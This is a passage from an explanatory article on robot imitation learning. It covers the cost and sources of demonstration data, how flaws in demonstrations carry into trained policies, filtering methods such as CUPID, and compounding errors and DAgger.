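Here $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are positive numbers fitted to the results. A power law has diminishing returns. For the mouse task, 32 pairs gave a score of about 0.93, and Fanqi Lin and colleagues predict from their fitted curve that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. That is more than twice the number of scenes in DROID, for the single task of placing a mouse on a pad. The prediction extends a line fitted to six points well beyond the data, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

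The researchers tested their approach on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data for both in one afternoon, with 32 pairs per task and 50 demonstrations per pair. The robot succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in eight unfamiliar places. This is encouraging for robots that do one simple task, but a household robot needs hundreds of skills, and the study did not test whether variety in one task helps with another.

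Collecting more varied demonstrations lowers the recording share in the cost formula. Each new room requires packing, travelling and setting up, all of which are slow with a humanoid robot. Even at AgiBot's drinks station, changing the cups took time away from recording.

### Later tests

Studies from 2026 mostly support the result. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 policies for two tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks, and tested each one 480 times on unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar place. More variety in the training objects improved performance and reduced the number of demonstrations needed per object, again with diminishing returns. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) found a similar pattern for stacking cups in simulation. Adding demonstrations in a fixed set of scenes eventually stopped helping, but spreading 1,000 demonstrations over more scenes, from 10 up to 1,000,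 kept improving performance in new scenes.

The kind of variety also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), practising with one object in up to 16 scenes raised performance in new scenes by more than 30 percentage points, but the gain did not carry over to new objects. Practising with eight objects did help with new ones under one of the two training methods. The study used reinforcement learning rather than behaviour cloning, so it is only indirect evidence about demonstrations, but it suggests that a collection may need both many objects and many scenes.

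Precision increases the need for data even when the room never changes. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to push a peg into a hole and varied the clearance $P$ between them. The number of demonstrations $N$ needed for a given success rate fitted the curve

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

where $m$ and $n$ are fitted numbers and $c$ is the smallest clearance that the whole system, including its cameras, can handle. As $P$ approaches $c$, the fraction grows without limit. For a 70% success rate, the fitted values give about 720 demonstrations at a clearance of 10 mm, 9,300 at 5 mm and 100,000 at 4 mm (taking the logarithms to base 2, which makes the paper's fitted values consistent with one another). The last figure is an extrapolation, since the training sets were mostly far smaller. A script with perfect knowledge of the peg's position produced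 the demonstrations, so human ones might give different numbers. Xu and colleagues found that better equipment, such as a camera on the wrist, lowered $c$. Past a certain point it may be cheaper to buy a camera than to record another ten thousand attempts.

*Physical AI* calls the benefit of varied demonstrations the most consistent finding in this area, but notes that controlled studies remain rare. A large dataset also does not guarantee a capable robot. Allshire and colleagues compared six policy designs on an internal collection of 7,000 hours, about twice the size of the one they released. The best design for putting bottles in a bin succeeded in 73.5% of attempts, but the best for turning mugs upright fully succeeded in 2%.

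### Handheld grippers

Handheld grippers are the strongest argument that demonstrations are becoming cheap. Collecting data with them doesn't require buying a robot, and it is easier to move between places. The Standard reports that Chinese companies offer people around 20 yuan an hour to collect data this way. In Fanqi Lin and colleagues' study, four people produced 3,200 demonstrations in an afternoon. If the afternoon lasted five hours, each person produced one about every 22 seconds, including travel between places. The tasks were short, but this is still much faster than AgiBot's drinks station, which produced one demonstration every 2 minutes 24 seconds.

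Suppose that, per hour, the wage is 20 yuan, the gripper costs 1 yuan, and supervision still costs 11. If people record for 40% of the shift and 90% of the recordings are valid, the formula gives a cost of about 89 yuan per usable hour, a tenth of the figure for the humanoid robot.

Some recordings fail because software has to work out the gripper's movements from its camera images, which is difficult where surfaces are plain. Fanqi Lin and colleagues found about 90% of their recordings valid overall. Varied locations made the data valuable, but they also had higher losses. When the team moved between 32 places, 87–89% of recordings were valid, compared with 98–99% when it stayed in one place and changed objects.

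A basic handheld gripper also doesn't measure how hard it presses. And a person can move it along a path that a robot's arm is too short, slow or stiff to follow, a problem that goes unnoticed until a robot tries to repeat the recorded motion.

### Video from a head-mounted camera

Video is even easier to collect. Amirian and colleagues, who work for a data company, gathered 10,124 hours from 12,227 people wearing phones on their heads in their own workplaces and homes. The recordings cover 15,548 environments, compared with 564 scenes in DROID. Micro1, another company, has about 4,000 contributors producing more than 160,000 hours a month, according to Humanoid Guide's *Human video data emerges as key to training humanoid robots*. If that is right, they record more than the Maniformer total in six weeks.

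People who film demonstrations are paid little. Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in her fifties, earns 20 yuan an hour for filming herself doing chores six hours a day, according to a Rest of World report carried by Scroll.in. In New York, the startup Shift offered to clean apartments for free so it could film the cleaners' work with cameras in their caps.

But the wage is a small part of the cost. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that capturing an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan and preparing it for robot training costs another 500–700, as EconoTimes reported in *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). If this secondhand estimate is roughly right, processed video costs 600–800 yuan an hour, which is within the 500–1,000 yuan that buyers pay for recordings made on a robot. An hour of video may contain many more completed tasks, because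 people work much faster with their own hands. However, some buyers specify the lighting, background and movements, and demand exclusive rights, so the vendor can't spread the cost over several customers.

Processing may become cheaper. The Chinese retailer JD.com says it has cut its processing costs by 60% and that 95% of its data is valid, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*. The company has an interest in these figures, and without a definition of "valid" they are hard to compare with anyone else's. Amirian and colleagues rely heavily on AI models to label tasks and remove unusable footage. Even after filtering, both hands were visible in only 76.3% of the sampled frames. The labels describe what the person is doing but leave out the joint commands, finger positions and contact forces that a robot needs.

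*EgoScale* pretrained a policy for a robot hand on 20,854 hours of human video. The policy's average success rate was 54% higher than without pretraining, and it folded shirts with up to 88% success after a single robot demonstration. However, training also included matched human and robot demonstrations, so the results don't show how well video works alone. Robotics professor Alan Fern told Rest of World that using such data to prepare robots for arbitrary environments was "just very unproven".

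### Simulated and reversed demonstrations

A simulator can supply the robot actions that video lacks. Understanding AI reports that the Allen Institute for AI produced 5,704 hours of simulated trajectories in 94,200 different environments. Software generated the trajectories, so nobody had to teleoperate a robot or clear up afterwards. A policy trained on them could control a real arm well enough to put an apple on a plate.

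The project kept to rigid objects and ones with simple moving parts, which simulators handle well. Inserting a peg, folding cloth, handling food and pouring liquids all depend on physics that is harder to simulate. These are also many of the tasks people want robots to do. An operator can teleoperate a simulated robot instead of having software generate the motion. Allshire and colleagues released 400 hours of demonstrations collected this way with ABC-130K. This method requires no physical robot but still takes the operator's time.

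Qiao and colleagues found another way to save that time. Pulling a peg out of a hole is much easier than putting it in, and a recording of a removal played backwards looks a lot like an insertion. The robot tries to insert the peg, then uses a separate policy to take it out again, which resets the scene for the next attempt. Software reverses the recordings of successful removals. It can't reuse the original commands, so it calculates new ones from each gripper position to the next.

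The reversed recordings are rough, so the system cuts out stretches where the gripper hardly moved and speeds up slow ones. A network trained on the robot's insertion attempts, including failures, then estimates how close each moment is to success, and the system discards stretches that make no progress. The policy trains on the remaining recordings and a few ordinary insertion demonstrations, and the cycle repeats. Qiao and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier reversal and reinforcement-learning methods, both in simulation and on a real robot.

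The method reduces the largest term in the cost formula, because the robot does its own resetting. Someone still has to demonstrate the removal and, a few times, the insertion. A reversed removal also lacks the small corrections a person makes when a peg catches on the rim, and pulling a peg out involves different forces from pushing it in. The method also doesn't work for tasks that can't be run backwards, such as pouring coffee.

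Robots already doing paid work might provide the cheapest demonstrations. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described the difficulty to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem". A robot has to be useful before anyone will deploy it, and making it useful probably takes a lot of data.

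## How flaws in demonstrations end up in the trained robot

Behaviour cloning treats every recorded action as correct. If an operator waits for a delayed camera image, swings the coffee pot off course for no reason and then pours perfectly, training pushes the policy to reproduce the wait and the swing as well as the pour. Random wobbles partly cancel out over many recordings, but habits that operators share and problems with what the cameras recorded do not, so a larger collection can contain the same flaws as a small one.

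### Wasted motion

The Maniformer team's *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* measures how much of an operator's wasted motion a policy keeps. The team trained four versions of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, to move a block with the right arm and then again with the left. Each version learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. In these flawed demonstrations, the wrists travelled a third further than in the others, and the motion had 1.8 times as much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

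| | 0% flawed | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path, demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path, trained robot (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Jerk, demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk, trained robot (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Time to final release, trained robot (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

Between the cleanest and the most flawed data, the average path in the demonstrations grew by 21.5 cm and the robot's path by 19.4 cm, so the policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance. It reproduced only 45% of the extra jerk. A likely reason is that jerks come at different moments in different recordings and partly average out, while a detour lasts long enough for the policy to learn it as part of the route.

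The robot took 29% longer when 80% of its training data was flawed. Nearly half of that slowdown appeared at 20%, although some of the team's results come from a single training run, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain. The policy plans its actions in short batches. At 20%, the robot's jerk had hardly changed, but the mismatch in speed between consecutive batches had risen from 36% to 58%. The team suspects that pauses in the demonstrations are to blame, because they pair the same scene with both moving and standing still.

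Checking only whether the block arrived would miss a long detour in a recording, and checking only whether the trained robot succeeds may miss that it takes 33 seconds to do a 25-second job. The team recommends also checking path length, continuity of motion and time taken.

Those checks need care because extra motion has several causes. For *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked 40 passers-by in a university building to teleoperate an arm and add a topping to ice cream. They used different strategies, and their recordings contained both exploratory attempts and control errors. An exploratory attempt may be worthless to a robot that is supposed to know the task already, but some exploration is necessary, such as leaning over to see where an object is.

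### Missing information

The same Maniformer study includes a task in which looking around is essential. The team put a block outside the robot's initial field of view, and operators had the robot pick it up with the nearer hand. Some operators stood in the room and could see the block themselves. Others had the same view as the robot but knew the block's position beforehand and reached for it straight away. In the remaining recordings, the operator made the robot lean over until the block was in view before choosing a hand. The team tested a policy trained on each kind of recording 30 times:

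| What the operator did | Robot chose the correct hand | Robot picked and placed the block |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Knew its position beforehand | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot look first | 100% | 60% |

Without the search, the robot's choice of hand was no better than a coin toss. Write $o$ for what the robot observes and $c$ for the cue that only the operator has, here the side the block is on. Behaviour cloning can at best learn the operator's behaviour averaged over the possible cues:

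$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid o)\, \pi_{\text{operator}}(a \mid o, c)$$

If the block is on the left half the time and the picture looks the same either way, the best available policy gives each hand a probability of 50%. More recordings only make that estimate more precise.

The 53% result shows that restricting the operator to the robot's cameras isn't enough if the operator already knows the answer. The recording has to include the search, and the policy needs access to what the search revealed. The difference in hand choice is far too large to be luck. The rise in completed tasks from 40% to 60% is less certain because it amounts to six more completions in 30 trials.

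### Cues that predict an action without causing it

A policy can also go wrong because its observations include too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a pedestrian, but the light predicts braking very well in the recordings, because a driver who was braking a fraction of a second ago is usually still braking now.

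Suppose a recording has 1,000 time steps and ten separate periods of braking. A policy that brakes whenever the brake indicator light is on errs only at the 20 steps where the driver starts or stops braking. It is right 98% of the time without using any information about the road. When this policy drives the car, the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on, so the car never brakes.

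This mistake, called causal confusion, is hard to detect from recordings because the light and the pedestrian appear together in them. One appears without the other only when the policy's own actions determine what it sees next.

To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on the same computer-generated demonstrations. The tasks included driving a car up a hill, controlling a simulated one-legged robot and playing the video game Pong. One policy in each pair also received the previous action, which was shown in Pong as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both policies almost perfectly predicted the actions in demonstrations that weren't used for training. But when they had to perform the task, the policy with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other or failed completely. In Pong, it played worse even though it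 predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately.

The paper also reproduces results by Wang and colleagues on driving in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Adding the car's recent path to the observation improved predictions on demonstrations held out from training. But when driving, the policy with this history covered an average of 145 units of distance, compared with 269 without it, and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the distances are stronger evidence.

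A robot can learn to rely on an irrelevant object that happens to appear in its demonstrations. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), someone teaches a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, in which case it will fail when someone moves the bowl.

One remedy is to find which inputs the policy should ignore. De Haan's team trained a single network while randomly switching off some of its inputs, so that it could act on any subset. They then let the agent attempt the task with different subsets and estimated which inputs went with higher reward. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, too many to try, so they fitted a simple model that gives each input its own weight. For the hill-climbing car and the one-legged robot, tens of attempts were enough to identify the right inputs.

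The method needs inputs that are already separated into causes and distractions, and camera pixels are not. It also needs either a reward or an expert who can say what to do in selected situations, so the recordings alone are not enough. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the tests used simplified environments with the distraction added on purpose. Its own method does not require the policy to attempt the task during training, but it assumes that the distraction is the previous action, which is common when a policy sees a history of observations. *GABRIL* (2025) used recordings of where people look to steer the policy towards the relevant parts of the image. This makes each demonstration more informative but requires tracking the demonstrator's eyes.

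### Operators who disagree

Two good demonstrations can also combine into a bad policy, as with the operator who reached around the sugar bowl on different sides on different days. Suppose half of the recordings pass 10 cm to the left of the bowl and half pass 10 cm to its right. If the policy outputs a single position $x$, measured from the middle of the bowl, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x + 10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - 10)^2 = x^2 + 100$$

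The error is smallest at $x = 0$, where the pot hits the bowl. Passing safely on the left every time gives an error of 200, twice as much as hitting the bowl. An uneven split doesn't necessarily help. If 70% of the recordings go left, the output with the smallest error is 4 cm left of centre, where the pot still hits a bowl 12 cm wide.

Policies avoid this if they can represent several separate good actions. A mixture policy outputs a few bell curves, each with its own centre and probability, and picks an action from one of them. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them in steps into an action, so different starting numbers can lead to the left or right path. Outputting a single bell curve isn't enough, because one fitted to these recordings would also be centred on the bowl. A policy that can represent both paths also has to keep to one, which is easier if it receives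 its recent actions as input or plans several steps at once.

Real operators differ in skill as well as in route. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, collected demonstrations on simulated robots for a benchmark called robomimic. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. For most of the tasks, six operators also recorded 50 each, two of them experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The researchers trained one kind of policy that sees only the current moment and another with a memory of recent observations. These are the success rates for policies that used camera images:

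| Task | No memory, one operator | No memory, six operators | Memory, one operator | Memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can to a bin | 97% | 85% | 98% | 96% |
| Fitting a square nut on a rod | 62% | 46% | 82% | 77% |
| Passing a hammer between two arms | 55% | 19% | 72% | 42% |

The six operators supplied 50% more demonstrations but produced worse policies on all three tasks. On the easiest task, lifting a cube, all these policies succeeded 100% of the time. All the figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported its best result.

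The comparison doesn't separate disagreement between operators from poor skill, but two other tests help to do so. In the first, the researchers replaced the mixture of bell curves with a single output. This hurt the policies trained on demonstrations from six operators. On the hammer task, success fell by 58% of its previous value when the policy had exact object positions instead of images. This is roughly what one would expect if the operators were taking different routes.

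The other test split the operators by skill, again with exact object positions. On the nut task, a policy without memory succeeded 59% of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, and 22% when trained on 100 from the two least experienced. Combining the two sets lowered its success rate from 59% to 47%, but raised that of a policy with memory from 66% to 73%. Whether clumsy demonstrations do harm therefore depends partly on the type of policy. Quality still mattered for the policy with memory, which reached 84% when trained on 200 demonstrations from the single proficient operator.

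The benefit of memory is hard to reconcile with the driving results, where a history of the car's path made performance worse. Human operators also respond to what just happened. Someone who has just missed a grasp behaves differently from someone approaching for the first time, and a policy without memory can't distinguish the two situations. So history may contain both a necessary cue and a misleading one, and which matters more probably varies with the task. Other added inputs did hurt in robomimic, where policies given exact object positions succeeded 49–88% less often when they also received the gripper's speed or extra joint readings.

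Researchers cannot settle such choices by checking how well a policy predicts demonstrations left out of training. When Mandlekar and colleagues chose the version of a policy with the lowest prediction error, it performed 10–100% worse than the best version from the same training run. They could identify the best version only by having the robot attempt the task.

Labelling the bad recordings does not always solve the problem either. For each of 100 starting positions, an operator recorded one successful attempt at moving the can and one in which the robot tossed it out of the bin. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded attempts and their rewards without making new ones, should be able to tell these apart, but two standard algorithms succeeded 45% and 6% of the time. Simple behaviour cloning, which ignores the rewards, reached 64%, and a method that combined rewards with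 memory did best, at 75%. Methods have advanced since these 2021 results, but the six-operator recordings are still a common test, and *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) uses 900 of them to evaluate a newer offline method.

Differences between robots can make demonstrations conflict even when the operators act the same way. Suppose two robots hold an arm in the same position, but one is miscalibrated and records a joint angle of 34° where the other records 30°. A policy trained on data from both to predict joint positions from images then has two different targets for the same image. A diffusion policy could represent both, but only one is correct for the robot it is controlling.

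The Maniformer team reduced this problem by predicting changes in joint angles, because a constant error cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the next. The error remains in the joint positions that the policy observes. To see how much it mattered there, the team added artificial errors to recordings of a robot handing a test tube from one arm to the other and inserting it in a rack. Each policy learned from 100 recordings, and the success rates are for the precise later part of the task, over 30 trials:

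| Training recordings | Success |
|---|---|
| All correctly calibrated | 63% |
| 25 correct, 75 with errors | 67% |
| All with errors, mostly in one direction | 27% |
| All with errors that average to zero | 20% |

Correct readings in a quarter of the recordings were enough to make the rest usable. Errors that cancelled out across the collection were no better than errors that did not, because each recording still contained its own wrong readings. The team suggests that a policy can cope with inconsistent training data if it relies more on the cameras. But all 30 trials failed when the robot was miscalibrated at the time of use.

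### Demonstrations that do not show what the person wants

The flaws described so far make a recording misleading about how to do the task. A recording can also be accurate, complete and skilful but show something the person doesn't want the robot to do.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the assumption that a self-driving car should copy its owner's driving style. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals, and were asked to drive as they would on real roads. The researchers scored how defensively each student drove, using measures such as distance to the car ahead, speed in turns and how early the student braked at an intersection.

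In a later session, the participants sat as passengers while the simulated car handled six of the same situations, combined into four tasks. For each task, they experienced four driving styles without knowing where any came from: their own recorded driving, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded. To keep participants from recognising their own driving, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out wobbles caused by the simulator's oversensitive steering. Participants then rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

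On average, the 15 participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own, and nine of them preferred someone else's driving on at least one task. But most thought they were choosing their own style. On each task, 80–93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, and 46–67% were wrong about which one that was. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated strongly with that of the style they thought was theirs ($r = 0.86$), which correlated much more weakly with that of their actual style ($r = 0.40$).

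A policy that copied these recordings perfectly would drive too aggressively for many passengers. Inferring a reward from them would not help, because that works only if the driver's behaviour reflects what the driver wants. Basu and colleagues conclude that learning a preferred style requires other kinds of input from users.

The evidence is only suggestive. The sample was small and young, the simulator gave no sensation of movement, and participants could choose from only four styles. The statistical test counted each person's preferences on several tasks as separate data points, which makes the sample seem larger than it is. The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks when each was analyzed separately. In one task, several participants had driven more defensively than any of the other styles and tended to prefer something a little bolder.

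The experiment also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because nobody asked the participants to show the car how they wanted it to drive. With that instruction, they might have driven more cautiously, as the researchers did when they recorded the defensive style. This could fix part of the problem, but people who misjudge how aggressively they drive may also misjudge how much to hold back. A style that feels comfortable to drive may also feel different to a passenger. Unlike a demonstration, a rating after a ride measures how the driving feels to a passenger, which is what the person will experience in the automated car.

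### Filtering the recordings

Discarding bad demonstrations requires knowing which ones are bad, and good-looking motion is an unreliable guide. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks demonstrations by their estimated effect on the trained robot's success.

Their method starts by training a policy on everything and letting it attempt the task, 25 times on a real robot or 100 times in simulation. Each rollout $i$ gets a result $R_i$, which is $+1$ for success and $-1$ for failure. The method then estimates how much each demonstration contributed to what the robot did in those rollouts. With $m$ rollouts of $H$ time steps each, the score of a demonstration $d$ is

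$$I(d) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{R_i}{H} \sum_{t \in \text{rollout } i} \; \sum_{k \in d} g(t, k)$$

Here $g(t,k)$ estimates how much more likely the robot's action at step $t$ would become if step $k$ of the demonstration counted for slightly more in training. The researchers compute this estimate from the trained network with an approximation called an influence function, which avoids retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn. A demonstration scores high if it made the actions in successful rollouts more likely, and low if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely. The researchers remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations and train again. They can use the same score to pick the most useful demonstrations from a new batch.

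In one test, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID, a data-curation method, traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the curated data succeeded in 84–88% of attempts.

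Another test reproduced causal confusion. The robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book was lying on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually came with a white background. The policy learned to pull horizontally when the background was white, knocked the upper book down, and succeeded in only 44% of attempts. Filtering out the demonstrations that had created this association raised success to 84%. On a third task, tying rope around a cleat in a figure of eight, filtering and selection raised the success rate by an average of 38%. Each real-robot result comes from 25 attempts, which is enough to establish the largest of these gains but not to measure their size precisely.

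CUPID's results also cast doubt on human ratings of demonstrations. Another method, DemInf, favors recordings whose actions are varied but predictable from the situation. On the robomimic data, it selected demonstrations from more skilled operators than CUPID did, yet the policies trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better. In the recycling bin task, DemInf gave the pick-and-place demonstrations lower scores because they varied more, and the robot kept sliding the bin. Screening recordings by path length could lead to a similar mistake, since lifting a bin or leaning over to look for a block takes more movement than the shortcut.

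Combining CUPID's score with a measure of quality worked best on the six-operator data. On the two-armed hammer task, a policy trained on less than a third of the 300 demonstrations, selected this way, outperformed the published version of the same type of policy. The combination did badly on the bin and bookshelf tasks, where the problem was a fragile strategy or a misleading background rather than clumsy motion. Filtering also helped π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model, so bad demonstrations still hurt performance despite the model's extensive earlier training.

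But not every dataset contains demonstrations worth removing. About 15% of the cube-lifting data was enough for top performance, while removing almost any demonstration of the nut task made the policy worse. The nut result fits Mandlekar and colleagues' finding that policies with memory improved when the weaker operators' recordings were added. CUPID doesn't determine how many demonstrations to discard, and it scores them one at a time, although two recordings may each be redundant only because the other is present. Agia and colleagues also note that calculating the scores takes about as much computing as training the policy, and that the scores are noisy when there are too few rollouts. The rollouts themselves take robot time, and each one must be judged a success or a failure.

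Filtering discards recordings that have already been paid for. If a filter keeps only a third of otherwise acceptable recordings, the cost of collecting each remaining hour triples, from 875 to 2,625 yuan in the earlier worked example. Preventing a flaw, for instance by reducing the delay that makes operators overshoot, avoids paying for recordings that nobody will use.

A filter can only choose from what operators recorded. Filtering worked for the recycling bin because a third of the demonstrations already used the better strategy. If every operator had known where the hidden block was and reached straight for it, no subset of the demonstrations would have included a search. CUPID's success-or-failure score also can't distinguish a quick success from a slow one, so a detour that every operator makes may survive the filtering. Such a score would likewise miss that a car arrived safely but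 drove too aggressively for its passenger. Adding comfort to the score would first require asking the passenger, and would help only if some of the recorded drives were comfortable.

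## Why imitation fails in situations nobody demonstrated

Even flawless demonstrations leave something out. A skilled operator rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings rarely show how to get out of it.

Suppose the coffee robot's policy moves the pot three millimetres too far left. The next picture from the wrist camera shows the mug at a slightly different angle from any in the recordings. The policy was never trained on such a picture, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the pot ends up eight millimetres off. The picture after that differs even more from the recordings. A few steps later the pot may be somewhere no operator ever took it, and the policy's output there is close to arbitrary.

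Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the trained policy meets. It arises here because a robot's actions determine what it sees next. An image classifier doesn't have the same problem, because calling a cat a dog has no effect on the next photograph. Let $d_{\pi^*}$ be the distribution of states the operator visits and $d_\pi$ the distribution the learned policy visits. Behaviour cloning minimises the average error over $d_{\pi^*}$, but the robot's success depends on its errors over $d_\pi$.

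### How quickly errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

An attempt lasts $T$ time steps, and $J$ is its expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The operator's policy is $\pi^*$ and the learned policy is $\pi$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the operator's, averaged over the states the operator visits.

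One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of a slip, which is at most $T\varepsilon$ over the whole attempt. The other comes from the number of steps a slip can spoil, which is at most $T$.

Take $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, and let the cost be the number of wrong steps. About one attempt in ten contains a slip. If the policy never recovers from its first slip, every later step is wrong too, which means about 50 wrong steps in an attempt with a slip and about 5 on average over all attempts. If it recovers from every slip at once, the average is 0.1. Longer attempts widen the gap:

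| Steps | Recovers at once | Each slip spoils ten steps | Never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about 1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | about 2 | 19 | 40 |
| 600 | 0.6 | about 6 | 149 | 360 |

A typical ALOHA demonstration has about 600 steps. At that length, a policy that matches the operator 99.9% of the time on the recordings could still get a quarter of its steps wrong.

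The quadratic growth is a worst case. It does occur on some problems, so no better limit holds for every task. But on many tasks, mistakes are easier to correct. The mug stays where it is while the pot drifts, so a policy that has seen the mug from several angles may steer back towards it.

### Collecting the learner's own mistakes

More demonstrations don't necessarily teach a policy to recover from mistakes. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) used laps driven by a person to train a policy to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps did not reduce how often the trained kart fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and taught the policy little about recovering.

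The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy trained on its play often got stuck against an obstacle, a position that never appeared in its training data.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert performs the task, and behaviour cloning trains a first policy on the recordings.
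2. The policy attempts the task itself, and the system records the states it reaches.
3. The expert names the right action for each of those states.
4. The system adds these examples to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the policy that does best in validation is the final one.

The expert can also control some of the steps in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't collect all its examples in places a better one would never visit. In Mario, this raised the average distance per stage slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,250 long. For the kart, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds it almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did.

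The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of $T$:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the best policy from $N$ rounds, $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate the best single policy could achieve on all the states visited in those rounds, and $O(1)$ is a remainder that does not grow with $T$. The important quantity is $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within ten steps, $u$ is about 10, and an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps adds about one wrong step plus the remainder.

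The improvement therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable. If a slip knocks the mug off the table, even the expert can't rescue the attempt, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the limit is quadratic again. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. And $\varepsilon_N$ may be larger than the original $\varepsilon$, because the states an imperfect policy gets into can be harder to learn from than those on the expert's route.

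### The expert's side of the bargain

When the expert is a planning program, naming the right action a few thousand times takes only computing time. A human expert has to look at a situation that arose under someone else's control and say what they would have done, without feeling the controls or seeing what their answer leads to. That answer is a single joystick position for a kart, but fourteen joint and gripper targets, fifty times a second, for a two-armed robot like ALOHA.

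Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared how well people teach a robot through ordinary demonstrations ("human-centric" sampling) and by labeling the robot's own attempts, as in DAgger ("robot-centric" sampling). Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. The arm could only rotate at its base and extend, and an overhead camera supplied the policy's input.

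Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. For the human-centric policy, they gave 40 more. For the robot-centric (DAgger) policy, they instead watched half-speed video of 40 of the robot's attempts, in two rounds of 20, and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved. The researchers tested each policy from 30 new starting positions. The human-centric policies succeeded about 60% of the time and the robot-centric policies about 40%.

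Part of the trouble was that the students couldn't label actions reliably. Five of them later teleoperated the robot and then tried to reproduce their own commands through the labelling screen. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm. The robot's own attempts also took it into places where it would have had to back up or change direction sharply, and the DAgger policies had larger errors on held-out examples from their own training data.

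This was a pilot study with a simple robot and only two rounds of labels. More rounds might have let DAgger catch up, but labelling seems unlikely to be easier for a robot with more joints.

In simulation, where the labels were perfect, DAgger's advantage depended on the type of policy. Laskey and colleagues generated 100 small grid worlds in which an agent had to reach a goal square and avoid penalty squares. DAgger did better when the policy was a linear classifier, which was too simple to reproduce the expert's behaviour. With large decision trees, which could reproduce it, ordinary demonstrations did just as well. Making 30% of the labels random slowed learning with both methods but did not give either an advantage.

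They also constructed a case in which DAgger does worse than ordinary demonstrations, even with a perfect expert. A point has to move to a target, and beyond the target is a region where the point is four times as heavy. The expert never goes there, but early DAgger policies do, and the expert labels what to do there. The linear policy then has to compromise between two sets of rules when it needed only one. As a result, it fails to match the expert's performance, which ordinary demonstrations achieved. A more flexible policy could learn both sets of rules, so this problem concerns simple policies more than DAgger in general.

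### Taking over instead of labelling

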